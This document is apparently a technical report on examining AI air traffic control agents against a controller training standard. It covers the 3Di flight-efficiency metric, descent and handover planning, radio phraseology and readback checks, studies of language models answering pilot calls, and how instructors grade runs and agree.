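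McEnteggart and Whidborne (2015), in *A Trajectory Optimization Based Analysis of the 3Di Flight Efficiency Metric*, set out the formula. The horizontal part is the extra distance as a share of the shortest distance:

σ = (distance flown − shortest distance) / shortest distance

The vertical part adds up every period of level flight below the requested level. Each period contributes

ν = t(L − l) / (T × L)

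where t is the time spent level, l is the flight level, L is the requested flight level and T is the duration of the flight. Level flight above the requested level counts as zero.

Suppose BAW123 is on a 60-minute flight, has requested FL350 and spends four minutes at FL320. Then ν is 4 × 30 / (60 × 350), or about 0.006. Four minutes at FL100 would contribute about 0.048, which is about eight times as much. The formula adds up ν separately for the climb, cruise and descent, then combines the three totals with σ, using weights that NATS estimated from the fuel burned on 174,000 flights. The score also includes terms that multiply σ by each of the three totals.

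The weights are based on fuel use, but the score does not include fuel use as a term. McEnteggart and Whidborne tested the effect of this by simulating three ways for an Airbus A321 to climb to FL220.

| Climb | Fuel, kg | Time, seconds | Level flight below FL220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-saving climb found by an optimiser | 1,265 | 807 | Yes |
| Standard climb from the BADA performance model | 1,376 | 843 | No |
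| Climb at a constant angle | 1,458 | 1,046 | No |

The optimiser's aircraft levelled off at low altitude to gain speed and then climbed quickly. It burned the least fuel of the three but would have had the worst 3Di score. The other two would both have scored zero, although their fuel burn differed by 82 kg. The researchers left out the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet and did not expect anyone to want to fly these climbs in practice. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap in the formula than of a common error in real scores. It also matters less in an area control sector, where most aircraft arrive already flying fast.

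Descents are more of a concern for the exam. According to the industry guide, the gradient of a descent does not affect the score. An agent that starts its descent as late as possible and one that starts early and descends gently both score zero for that part of the flight. An agent that starts early and descends at the normal rate levels off before the boundary and scores worse than zero, even though it leaves the most room for error.

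When the CAA consulted on the measure in 2011, Eurocontrol also objected that the requested level comes from the flight plan, which may already reflect restrictions that NATS imposed. The UK had 2,395 standing agreements about levels. A flight with an inefficient plan could therefore get a perfect score for following it. This is a serious weakness when measuring national performance, but it matters little when comparing agents on the same exercise, because every agent receives the same flight plans.

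The measure may also change. NATS says in *Toward a greener sky* (2025) that 3Di has been the industry benchmark since 2012 and remains a core part of its environmental reporting. But it was developing a new measure, with its 2028 to 2032 plans in mind, after airlines asked for figures such as holding time and planned versus actual fuel. An exam report that includes a 3Di score should give the formula and weights used.

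### Whether an agent should control like a person

Kent and colleagues expect instructors to review Mallard's solutions for "human-likeness". MBT has no such criterion, but familiarity seems to affect the Controlling grade. Carvell and colleagues compare Hawk, whose rules came partly from interviews with experts, with Falcon, another Project Bluebird agent. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels, which an optimisation algorithm adjusts. Hawk did better for Controlling in the first exam. They attribute this to Hawk's techniques being easier for instructors to recognise. Falcon tended to look for highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

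#### The case for recognisable technique

A controller who supervises an agent has to anticipate what it will do next. In a study by Procter and colleagues, controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon, and found Hawk easier to follow. They valued Falcon's complete plans for each aircraft, but one said it was "a lot to interpret". Safe behaviour alone did not earn their trust. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to put an early plan in place for a pair of aircraft.

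Unfamiliar solutions can also be awkward to deliver by radio. For example, an optimised path might save 1 mile but require six small turns where a standard solution needs two. At ten seconds an instruction, the four extra turns would add 40 seconds of radio time to shorten the flight by less than nine seconds for an aircraft flying at 420 knots.

In an experiment reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional controllers used a program that suggested how to resolve conflicts. They accepted suggestions more often, and responded faster, when the suggestions matched their own way of working.

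#### The case against marking down the unfamiliar

In the same line of research, the matching suggestions were disguised replays of each controller's own earlier solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers rejected 61 of these 256 suggestions, or 24%. If controllers reject nearly a quarter of their own solutions when these seem to come from a machine, an instructor's dislike of an agent's solution is weak evidence that the solution is bad.

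In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason. They had 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees, resolve the same right-angle conflict four times among other exercises. Ten used the same approach every time, by at least one of the researchers' definitions, but their approaches differed from one another. Six always instructed only one aircraft, but four chose one aircraft and two chose the other. Seven preferred to turn an aircraft to the right, and one always turned one to the left.

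The exercise was simple, with all traffic at one level and no climbs or descents. Real traffic offers more ways to resolve a conflict, so controllers might differ even more. If there are several human solutions, an agent cannot match all of them, and an instructor who expects one may mark the agent down for choosing another that a colleague would have used.

Westin, Borst and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Their program gave advice that matched the individual controller's habits, advice that matched the group's, and advice from an optimiser that ignored both. The kind of advice affected whether controllers accepted it. Their response to the optimised advice depended largely on how far apart the aircraft would pass, and was better when that distance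 was close to the margin they preferred.

A complaint that a solution looks wrong may therefore be about its margin, an objection that an instructor can state precisely and a program can check. These experiments also measured whether controllers accepted advice, which does not establish whether the advice was good.

#### Grading the practical cost

Instructors should be free to mark down an unfamiliar solution if they can name a practical problem with it, such as needing too many transmissions, leaving too small a margin or making the next clearance impossible to anticipate. If they cannot name a problem, they should describe the solution in the report without lowering the grade. Developers would still learn that it looked strange, and other instructors could say whether they agreed.

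Examiners can test whether a supervisor could follow what an agent is doing. They could pause a recording, briefly show the instructor the agent's plan, hide it, and ask what the agent will do in the next two minutes. Comparing the answers with the log would show whether an unusual method was also unpredictable. Recordings of qualified controllers, with their intentions noted beforehand, would provide a baseline.

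The drawback of accepting other methods from an agent is that a satisfactory grade for Controlling then shows only that its technique worked and that a controller could supervise it, not that it controls in the way the college teaches. A trainee who ignored the particular techniques taught in the Basic course would have to justify doing so.

### Leaving the sector as agreed

A coordination includes a level, a transfer point and an estimated time of transfer. Pepper and colleagues explain that some agreements apply automatically to a route, while controllers negotiate others for a particular flight. Sectors are stacked vertically as well as side by side, so an aircraft that misses its level may enter the wrong one. In January 2025, an assessor noted that one aircraft had missed its level by enough to involve two other sectors.

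#### A descent from FL360 to FL240

Suppose an aircraft at FL360 is 60 nautical miles from the sector exit, where it must be at FL240. It flies 7 miles a minute and descends at 2,000 feet a minute, so losing 12,000 feet takes six minutes and 42 miles. The descent must therefore start within the next 18 miles, or about two and a half minutes, unless the next sector agrees to another level.

Those 18 miles are less comfortable than they look.

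| Assumptions | Distance needed, nautical miles | Latest start, miles from now |
|---|---|---|
| 7 miles a minute, 2,000 feet a minute | 42 | 18 |
| The same with a pilot who responds 20 seconds late | 44.3 | 15.7 |
| The same as the first with an extra 30-knot tailwind | 45 | 15 |
| The same as the first at 1,500 feet a minute | 56 | 4 |
| Late pilot, tailwind and slow descent together | 62.5 | Already too late |

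An agent that waits the full 18 miles to start the descent leaves no margin for error. If the pilot responds 20 seconds late, the aircraft is still nearly 700 feet too high at the exit. If the agent starts the descent at once, the aircraft reaches FL240 with 18 miles to spare but burns more fuel in level flight. A reasonable plan starts the descent somewhere between these two points, depending on how much the aircraft's performance might vary.

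Some agents already use this calculation. In the action-stacking study, Carvell and colleagues gave their agent the difference between an aircraft's distance to the exit and the distance the aircraft needed to reach its exit level at 2,000 feet a minute. Mallard's initial plan for each aircraft is a continuous descent that reaches the exit level as late as possible, so an examiner should check how much margin the plan leaves.

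The agent can also order a descent that must be complete by a given waypoint, which lets the simulated pilot choose when to start. Agents should be free to use this efficient clearance, but a successful exit is then weak evidence that the agent can judge a descent. The agent still has to make sure that the aircraft can start down at any time in the period allowed without conflicting with other traffic.

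#### When other traffic is in the way

Suppose another aircraft is crossing below at FL300. The agent clears the descending aircraft to FL310 and waits for the two to pass. The descending aircraft needs another three and a half minutes, or 24.5 miles, to get from FL310 to FL240, so it must leave FL310 before it has flown 35.5 of the 60 miles.

If the crossing aircraft is not clear until mile 40, only 20 miles remain. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descending aircraft would reach the exit at about FL253, 1,300 feet too high. The agent could ask for a descent of at least 2,450 feet a minute, if the aircraft can manage it, or lengthen the route by at least 4.5 miles. It could also turn the crossing aircraft earlier so that the descent need not stop. Turning it earlier is possible only if the agent foresaw the problem, so a missed exit level may be evidence about Planning as well as Coordination.

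A controller can also ask the next sector to accept a higher level. If the controller calls when the aircraft has flown 18 miles, the next sector has six minutes to rearrange its traffic, but if the call comes at mile 50, it has less than a minute and a half and may have to refuse.

The MBT exercises fix the agreements in advance, so they do not test whether an agent can renegotiate them. An examiner could add an exercise in which traffic or a slow descent makes the agreed exit level unachievable. A scripted program acting as the next sector would accept the agent's request for a change, refuse it or suggest another level. The log would record how soon the agent asked, how much notice it gave, and whether it then kept to the new agreement.

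#### Scoring the exit and the transfer

The examiner should also record how far each aircraft was from its agreed level and transfer point, and whether it was still climbing or descending, because a yes or no for each exit leaves out this useful information. The exam rules should state whether an aircraft has to be level at the boundary or only on its way to the agreed level, because instructors could otherwise grade the same exit differently.

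A plan can meet every exit condition and still be poor. Falcon's optimiser treats the exit conditions as requirements that any solution has to satisfy, so it could deliver every aircraft correctly while using inefficient or confusing routes.

The agent also has to transfer radio contact at the right time. If it does so too early, it can no longer instruct an aircraft that is still among the sector's traffic. If it does so too late, the next controller may be unable to start a climb or descent when needed. The log records each aircraft's distance from the boundary at transfer, and instructors can set an acceptable range for each exit. The examiner can also check whether a conflict was still unresolved at the transfer.

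### Whether the next controller gets a clear picture

Suppose two agents each deliver an aircraft to the exit at FL240, as agreed. One aircraft follows its planned route at normal speed. The other is on a heading 15 degrees to the right of its route and has been slowed, because its agent was keeping it behind slower traffic. Both agents meet MBT.COORD.001, which requires aircraft to leave as agreed. But the second aircraft could surprise the next controller, who might speed it up without knowing why it was slow.

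Kent and colleagues expect MBT to assess "handover clarity", among other things, but do not define it. A workable definition is that the next controller has complete and unambiguous information about what the aircraft is doing, what its pilot has been told and what still needs attention. MBT mostly tests the exit condition, and the agent does not have to explain anything to the next sector.

The following checks of handover clarity build on the published criteria, although most of the relevant ones are partly or wholly out of scope.

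| What the next controller needs | How an examiner could check it | Related MBT criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's current level, heading and speed instructions | Compare the information passed on with the last instructions in the log | COORD.004 |
| Notice that the aircraft is on a heading | Look for an agreement before the transfer, and for an instruction telling the pilot to report the heading to the next sector | COORD.005, COMMS.010 |
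| An aircraft in a suitable position for its onward route | Count the instructions needed to put it back on course | CONTROL.007 |
| Early notice of any change to the agreement | Measure the time from the request to the boundary, and check for a reply | COORD.002, COORD.003 |
| Warning of a conflict that the agent has not resolved | Continue the prediction past the boundary and compare it with what the agent passed on | COORD.007 |
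| A message with only one reasonable meaning | Have two controllers read it separately and write down what they understand | COORD.008 |

Before grading with these checks, an examiner should compare them with the sector's coordination procedures and with CAP 493, the CAA's manual for controllers. Procedures differ in what a controller has to say aloud, what the system passes on automatically and what standing agreements already cover. An agent should not lose marks for leaving out information that the next sector already gets another way.

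BluebirdDT would need a way for agents to send this information. The simplest would be a form that the agent, rather than the simulator, fills in before a transfer, with fields for level, heading, speed, restrictions and unresolved traffic. Even with a fixed form, the agent would have to decide, for example, whether a speed restriction still matters and which nearby aircraft to mention.

The most direct test would have a human controller run the sector next to the agent's, which BluebirdDT allows. Shortly after a transfer, the examiner could pause the simulation, hide the display and ask the controller what level the aircraft is cleared to, where it is heading, whether it has a speed restriction and what traffic could affect it. The examiner could then check the answers against the log.

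Some wrong answers would come from the controller's memory or a poor display. To allow for this, the examiner should repeat the test with a qualified controller in place of the agent, using the same traffic and the same form. The examiner could also count how often the receiving controller has to ask for missing information, which can be done in an ordinary run without pauses.

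## Scoring phraseology and radio communication

Controllers give most of their instructions by voice, so a good plan can still fail if the controller says the wrong number or the pilot mishears an instruction. Trainees receive a grade for Communication in every exercise, but MBT leaves out nearly all of this competency. Examiners will need a way to score it before agents talk to pilots. Researchers have begun testing language models that compose radio messages.

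### What trainees have to do on the radio

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Radiotelephony Manual* (2026), or CAP 413, prescribes the wording of radio messages in UK airspace. A controller gives the aircraft's callsign, then the instruction. British Airways flights use the radio name Speedbird, so a controller clears BAW123 to FL320 by saying "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level three two zero".

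Controllers say most numbers digit by digit. Flight levels in whole hundreds are an exception in the UK, where FL100 is "flight level one hundred". Under ICAO's international standard it is "flight level one zero zero", which pilots can confuse with "one one zero". An agent trained on foreign recordings could therefore use wording that is correct elsewhere but wrong in a British exam.

Controllers may shorten some callsigns after making contact, if confusion is unlikely. For example, G-ABCD becomes G-CD, but an airline callsign such as Midland 640 is not shortened. Pilots may shorten their own callsign only after the controller has done so. When two callsigns on the frequency are similar, the controller warns both pilots and can tell one of them to use a different callsign.

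A controller should include no more than three instructions or pieces of information in a message and speak at no more than 100 words a minute. Any condition normally comes before the instruction, as in "BIGJET 347, after passing North Cross, descend FL80", so that a pilot who replies too early does not block the condition. A new clearance cancels the restrictions in the old one unless the controller repeats them.

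To hand over an aircraft, the controller names the next unit and its frequency: "BIGJET 347, contact Wrayton Control, 129.125". Anything else the pilot must read back should normally go in an earlier, separate message. A controller who waits until the boundary to give a final climb instruction therefore needs time for two exchanges.

The pilot must read back levels, headings, speeds, routes and frequency changes in full, with the callsign. If the readback is wrong, the controller says "negative" and gives the correct version. In one CAP 413 example, a controller gives an altimeter setting of 1003, the pilot repeats it as 1013, and the controller answers "G-CD, Negative, QNH 1003". If the pilot reads nothing back, the controller must ask for a readback.

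### Coded commands and composed messages

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard all send coded commands, which a template can turn into standard wording. If the template wrongly produces "flight level one zero zero", every agent that uses it makes the same mistake, and a programmer can correct them all by fixing the template.

An examiner can test such a template once for each version of the software, using a short list of difficult cases. These might include FL100 and FL110, an airline callsign, a conditional climb, and the frequencies 129.125 (all six digits) and 118.000 ("one one eight decimal zero"). Grading the wording again in every run would add nothing. Runs do differ in whether the agent combines instructions sensibly, which aircraft it calls first, whether it leaves time for a handover and whether it detects a wrong readback.

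A language model composes each message and may word the same clearance differently each time, so the examiner has to score every message or a large sample. The model can also choose one clearance and transmit another. Suppose AEU666 is cruising at FL330, BAW123 has to level off below it, and the agent clears BAW123 to FL330. The error belongs under Safety and Planning if the agent chose FL330, but under Communication if it chose FL320 and transmitted the wrong level.

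To tell these apart, the examiner needs the agent to log the intended clearance in coded form before it composes the message. This is easy if one program chooses the clearance and a language model only puts it into words. If one model does both, the logged intention may not reflect how it reached the decision, but the examiner can still compare the message with a fixed record. The simulated aircraft should follow the message rather than the log, so that a wrong number in the message affects the traffic.

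### Scoring a message in layers

The examiner can check each message in five layers. The table shows these checks for a correct message and a fluent but wrong one. In both cases, the agent intended BAW123 to climb to FL320.

| Layer | What the examiner checks | "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level three two zero" | "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level three three zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
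| 1. Parsing | A program can find a callsign, an action and a value | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Callsign, action and value | The aircraft is on the frequency, and the action and value are valid for it | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Intended clearance | The message matches the log, including any conditions | Pass | Fail: FL330 is AEU666's level |
| 4. Readback | The agent checks the pilot's reply and corrects any error | Pass if it accepts FL320 | Pass only if it notices that FL330 is not what it intended |
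| 5. Radio time | The message is no longer than it needs to be | 10 words, 6 seconds | 10 words, 6 seconds |

The first layer needs a strict parser that accepts only the prescribed wording and a lenient one that accepts any message with a clear meaning. "Climb to flight level three two zero" would pass the lenient parser and fail the strict one, because British controllers leave out "to" before a flight level so that pilots don't mishear it as "two". An instructor should review the messages that only the lenient parser accepts, since CAP 413 expects controllers to use plain language when no standard phrase fits.

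The wrong message passes the second layer because FL330 would be an acceptable level for BAW123 in different traffic conditions. Only comparing the message with the log reveals the error. The agent has another chance to catch its mistake in the fourth layer. The pilot will correctly repeat "flight level three three zero", so the agent will find the error only if it compares the readback with the intended clearance rather than with its own message.

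At 100 words a minute, the message takes six seconds and the readback another six. If an agent instead says, "Speedbird one two three, good afternoon, I'd like you to go ahead and climb to flight level three two zero for me please", the clearance is correct, but its 23 words take nearly 14 seconds. If BAW123 needs both a turn and a climb, giving them in one message saves about five seconds by not repeating the callsign in a second message and its readback.

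#### Why the layers should not be averaged

If each layer were worth a fifth of the marks, the wrong message could score 60% or 80% even though it sends BAW123 to another aircraft's level. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a test of how well language models understand controllers' messages. It weights each part of a message by how serious 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India considered an error in it. Callsigns and levels have a weight of 1, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5, and speeds and frequencies 0.4.

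A weighted average of the parts would be

linear score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of part i, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers prefer a geometric score:

geometric score = exp[Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ]

Here ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The wrong message to BAW123 has the right callsign but the wrong level. Its linear score is 0.5, but its geometric score is about 0.003 because the correct callsign doesn't make up for the wrong level in geometric scoring.

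Chang and colleagues checked the scores against controllers' ratings of 200 model outputs. The geometric score correlated with the ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the linear score and 0.44 for a standard accuracy measure that treats all parts alike.

The geometric score still penalizes some errors too lightly. A message with the right callsign and level but a missing condition scores 0.10, more than thirty times as much as the wrong message to BAW123. Yet leaving out "after passing" a certain point could make an aircraft climb too early and cause the same loss of separation. An exam could fail any message that would make an aircraft do something the agent did not intend, and use the weights to sort the failures in the report.

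### Testing whether an agent checks readbacks

Pilots in a simulator usually read clearances back correctly, and an agent that ignored every readback might finish a run without a problem, so the examiner has to plant errors. Chang and colleagues provide a useful list of errors in their test set of 1,000 readbacks, which has 100 of each of ten types. Seven types contain errors, such as a wrong level, a missing heading, a callsign with two digits swapped, or a missing condition. The other three are correct, but some include filler words or an unusual number format.

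The test should include correct readbacks as well as wrong ones, because an agent could catch every error by challenging every pilot, but this would fill the frequency. The examiner should report how many errors the agent missed, how many correct readbacks it challenged, and whether it gave the right correction. Readbacks do not have to repeat every word. When a controller tells BIGJET 347 to contact Wrayton Control on 129.125, the model reply in CAP 413 leaves out "contact", so a program that looked for identical words would wrongly mark the reply as an error.

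Recent results are promising but come from artificial tests. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a small classifier and retrieved examples to a language model without retraining the model. On partly synthetic data, the system identified the type of readback with 91.05% accuracy, including exchanges that fitted none of the types it had learned, and corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks.

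When errors are rare, even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 readbacks are wrong, and a checker is right 91% of the time on both correct and incorrect ones. It would catch about nine of the errors but also challenge 89 correct readbacks. Examiners can plant more errors than pilots would normally make, but they should then recalculate the false alarms for a realistic error rate. Chang and colleagues similarly warn that their balanced test set does not show how often errors occur in live traffic.

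*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which humans detected readback errors with 95.6% accuracy and an automated system with 59.9%. A later system detected more than 80% of errors when its developers tested it on private data. To find a reasonable standard, examiners could test qualified controllers on the same planted errors as the agent.

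### Nine language models on a flight over San Francisco

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could take the controller's side of a real radio exchange. They transcribed the radio calls from a sightseeing flight in a small Cessna, whose pilot spoke to several ground, tower and approach controllers around San Francisco Bay. The transcript has 36 turns, each a pilot's call and a controller's reply. The models were given the pilot's calls one at a time, along with the conversation so far, and answered each call.

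The researchers tested nine models, six with downloadable weights and three commercial ones: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used five prompts, ranging from a short description of the role to a long script. They also varied whether they gave the model a transcript of another flight as an example, and whether the conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controller's. They ran each model three times on each of the 20 combinations, producing 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

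The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.5, to score the replies. For each one, they gave it the recent exchange, the real controller's reply as one acceptable answer, and the reply to be scored. It rated the reply from 1 to 5 on each of seven qualities. To save money, the researchers had it score only 4,500 replies, the 25 most similar to the real controller's from each combination of model and conditions. A human expert rescored 180 of these, 20 from each model.

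Across the 4,500 replies, the judge's scores averaged about 4.1 for both callsigns and conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, which means giving the right response to the pilot's call. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 4.2 for callsigns, 4.8 for conciseness and 2.9 for correctness. The averages for all 19,440 replies would probably be lower, because the judge scored only the replies closest to the real ones.

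The 180 replies the expert reviewed score higher than the full sample because half of them were drawn from replies the judge had rated 4 or 5 overall.

| Quality, average score out of 5 for the same 180 replies | Model judge | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Conciseness | 4.34 | 4.51 |
| Phraseology | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| Freedom from invented details | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Safety | 3.63 | 3.91 |
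| Operational correctness | 2.89 | 3.79 |
| Overall | 3.12 | 3.91 |

The expert scored phraseology and correctness about a point higher than the judge did, but the difference was only 0.17 for conciseness and 0.28 for safety, although Ghazanfari and colleagues describe it as about a point on every quality. Both the judge and the expert gave correctness the lowest score. The gap between callsigns and correctness was 1.5 points in the judge's scores and 1.1 in the expert's, so the models sounded better than they performed, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

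#### Where the judge and the expert disagreed

Late in the flight, while still in the air, the pilot told the tower he wanted to land and stop. Gemma-2-9B replied, "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu." The same taxi instruction appears in the transcript of the other flight, so the model may have copied it. The expert gave this reply 5 for phraseology and 1 for correctness, while the judge gave it 1 for both. The expert apparently graded the wording separately, whereas the judge lowered the phraseology score because the instruction was wrong. If this happened often, it would explain part of the large difference in that row of the table.

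In another case, the pilot was looking for a helicopter that the controller had pointed out. Gemma-2-9B responded with an altitude restriction and invented traffic approaching a runway. The judge gave the response 1 overall, but the expert gave it 5 for every quality, including freedom from invented details. The expert's ratings here are hard to defend, so the expert's higher scores do not prove the judge was too harsh.

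The expert's ratings were not blind either, since the form displayed the judge's scores. This probably made the two agree more than they otherwise would have. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean they put the replies in the same order. The study used only one expert, so it cannot show whether a second would have agreed any better.

#### What the fixed script left out

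The pilot's transmissions stayed the same whatever the models said. If a model gave a wrong altitude, the pilot still read back the altitude that the real controller had given. The proper response to that mismatch is "negative", but the real controller had nothing to correct and continued. The experiment therefore could not test whether the models checked readbacks, and a wrong instruction never led to a wrong manoeuvre or a request to repeat it. The models could also see the correct instruction in the readback, but only after they had given their own.

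The models had no radar data, so they could not have known about the nearby aircraft that many of the real replies warned pilots about. This may explain some of the low correctness scores, and an agent with radar data might do better. The judge had no radar data either, so when it gave GPT-5.4-mini full marks for clearing the Cessna to land, it could assess only whether the clearance suited the conversation.

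A high callsign score in this study would not carry over to a British exam, because the prompts required every model to use a shortened callsign even on first contact. CAP 413 requires the full callsign until the two stations have established communication. The study also covers just one American flight under visual rules, and newer models have replaced the commercial ones it tested, so its scores are best read as evidence about those models on that task.

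#### How earlier replies affected later ones

The long script produced the worst results when models saw their own earlier replies. The models began answering "Roger" even when the pilot needed an instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute this to excessive constraint and to errors that built up in the conversation. The script probably also contributed by prescribing "Roger" as the answer to more than a dozen kinds of call. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's removed most of the loss in similarity.

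Showing the models the example flight made the replies of eight of the nine more similar to the real ones, but had no clear effect on the judge's overall score. A developer who tuned an agent for similarity could therefore improve its style without improving its instructions.

The "Roger" loop is a reason for examiners to score whole conversations. A model that answers 36 calls well when they are tested separately may still fail when they form one conversation, because a mistake on the first call stays in its context for the next 35.

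### Why similarity is a poor score for one message

The researchers also tried to score replies automatically by comparing them with the real controller's. One method used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. For individual replies, embedding similarity was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.09 with the judge's overall score.

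Ghazanfari and colleagues explain that all air traffic control messages are similar in meaning. They share a small vocabulary and a narrow subject. "Climb flight level three two zero" and "climb flight level three three zero" are both about climbing to a flight level, so their embeddings may barely differ, even though the changed digit puts BAW123 at AEU666's level. Comparing embeddings works best when small differences in wording do not matter.

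ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, did better. Its correlation with the judge was 0.52 for individual replies and 0.93 for ranking the nine models by their averages. But it scores the wrong message to BAW123 above the polite 23-word version, which gives the right clearance. Compared with the correct message, the wrong one scores 0.90 because nine of its ten words match, while the polite version scores 0.61.

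Averaging over many replies can hide such failures, which is why ROUGE-L could rank models well. ROUGE-L may help a developer choose between two models, but an examiner deciding whether a particular clearance was right should compare its callsign, action and value with the log.

### When to use a model judge

A program can check a callsign or level exactly, so a model judge is more useful for judgments that need interpretation, such as whether a plain-language explanation is clear or whether a reply answers the pilot's question. The examiner should give the model the traffic situation and the intended clearance, and ask it to score wording and content separately.

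Before relying on a judge, the examiner can test it by changing one digit or callsign in each of 100 correct messages and counting how many of the altered messages it marks down. An instructor should then read every message that the judge scores low in the exam and a random sample of those it scores high. The random sample matters because a fluent but wrong message is most dangerous when the judge misses it.

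Ghazanfari and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and did not test it, so that it would not score itself. It did score two other models from the same company, and a judge might favour a style close to its own. Using judges from two companies would help to reveal such a bias, and instructors should record their own scores before they see either judge's.

### Agents that speak and listen

Speech introduces errors that a text exam cannot reveal. The agent has to recognise the pilot's words through noise and unfamiliar accents, and the pilot has to understand the agent's synthetic voice. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the share of messages that language models fully understood fell about tenfold under realistic voice conditions. Even when the models identified the type of instruction, they often got safety-critical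 details wrong, such as the runway or a limit on movement.

Chung trained a model that takes in speech directly and tested it on real radio recordings with Czech-accented English. It got 16.7% of words wrong. If errors were independent, about one in six ten-word messages would have no mistakes. Real errors cluster in the worst recordings, so the share of messages with no mistakes is probably higher.

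Chung also tested how well the model could pick out callsigns, commands and values from transcripts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.955 for callsigns but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values, and it got everything right in 21 of 56 samples. Chung attributes much of the error to inconsistent labels in the test data. In one case, the labels included "at" as part of a speed and the model left it out, which counted as an error although the meaning was the same. An examiner should decide how to treat such words before scoring an agent, or the score will partly reflect how the labellers divided up the sentences.

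The examiner can run a spoken exchange twice, once with text and once with audio, to find out where it goes wrong. If the agent catches a wrong readback in text but misses it in audio, speech recognition is the likely cause. The agent fails the readback whatever the cause, but the developers will know which part to fix.

Automatic transcription can also hide faults from the examiner. Chung found that the speech model got 1.18% of words wrong on simulated controller speech when the training transcripts left out the hesitation "ah", compared with 2.49% when they included it. Leaving out hesitations is sensible for finding out what a controller meant, but under CAP 413, speakers should avoid them, so a transcriber that drops them would remove evidence an instructor needs to grade delivery. The examiner should keep the audio and have an instructor listen to it.

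## Grading the runs and checking that instructors agree

Measures from the log can tell an instructor where to look, but people decide the result of an MBT exam. Carvell and colleagues follow the college's procedure closely:

1. The examiner briefs the instructor on MBT, including the parts of the Basic course that are out of scope.
2. The agent controls three summative exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
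3. The instructor writes a report on each run, with evidence for each competency.
4. The instructor grades each competency in each run on a four-level scale.
5. A certified assessor, who did not grade the runs, reads all the reports together and marks each competency Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory.

The briefing matters because instructors are used to judging trainees. It should also list the instructions that BluebirdDT accepts.

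| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully Achieved | The agent achieved the competency in full |
| Mostly Achieved | The agent made some minor errors |
| Partly Achieved | The agent made significant errors that cause concern |
| Not Achieved | The agent made major errors, showed a lack of technique, or both |

The written evidence should let someone who did not watch the run check the grade. For example, "At 14 minutes, the agent climbed BAW123 through AEU666's level without ensuring lateral separation (MBT.SAFETY.003)" lets the assessor find the moment in the replay and judge it, while "Safety was weak" is too vague to check. The instructor should also record which skills the exercise did not test. If no two aircraft met head-on, the run provides no evidence about how the agent handles head-on conflicts.

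The assessment has no numerical pass mark. The college expects trainees to get mostly full marks, and the assessor looks into every grade below Fully Achieved. A candidate is unlikely to fail for small, isolated errors but may fail for repeated errors or a flaw in technique. Suppose two agents get Mostly Achieved for Controlling in all three runs. One turns aircraft too late every time, and the other makes three unrelated slips. The assessor could reasonably fail the first agent and pass the second, although their grades are identical.

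### Why the grades are not averaged

A candidate must get Satisfactory in every competency to pass. The invented grade sheet below shows how averaging the grades could give a different result. It counts Fully Achieved as 4 and Not Achieved as 1, and lists the grades for the three runs in order.

| Competency | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Controlling | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
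| Planning | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Coordination | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Average of all 12 grades | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Likely result | Fail, with Safety Unsatisfactory | Pass, if the minor errors are isolated |

With a pass mark of 3.5, both agents would pass and Agent A would rank higher, despite significant safety errors in two out of three runs. Averaging also requires the step from Partly to Mostly Achieved to be equal to the step from Mostly to Fully Achieved, which nobody has established.

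The rule gives a candidate four chances to fail, so grading mistakes matter more. Suppose the assessor gets each competency wrong 10% of the time, independently. An agent that deserves to pass all four would then fail the exam 34% of the time, while an agent that deserves to fail one would pass only 7% of the time. Wrongly failing an agent is safer than wrongly passing one, but a developer whose agent narrowly failed could fairly ask whether another instructor would have given the same grades.

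### The agreement study

Carvell and colleagues used 19 runs of about 30 minutes each to test whether instructors agree. They converted trainees' runs from the college for replay in BluebirdDT and mixed them with replays of agents. At least seven college instructors graded each run independently. The researchers report a mean Spearman correlation of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

Spearman's correlation compares the order in which two instructors rank the same runs. If there are no ties, it is

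ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of runs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a run. It equals 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With only four grades there are many ties, so the usual method gives tied runs the average of their ranks and calculates an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Seven instructors make 21 pairs, and the mean is taken over all of them.

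Kendall's W measures the agreement of the whole group at once:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

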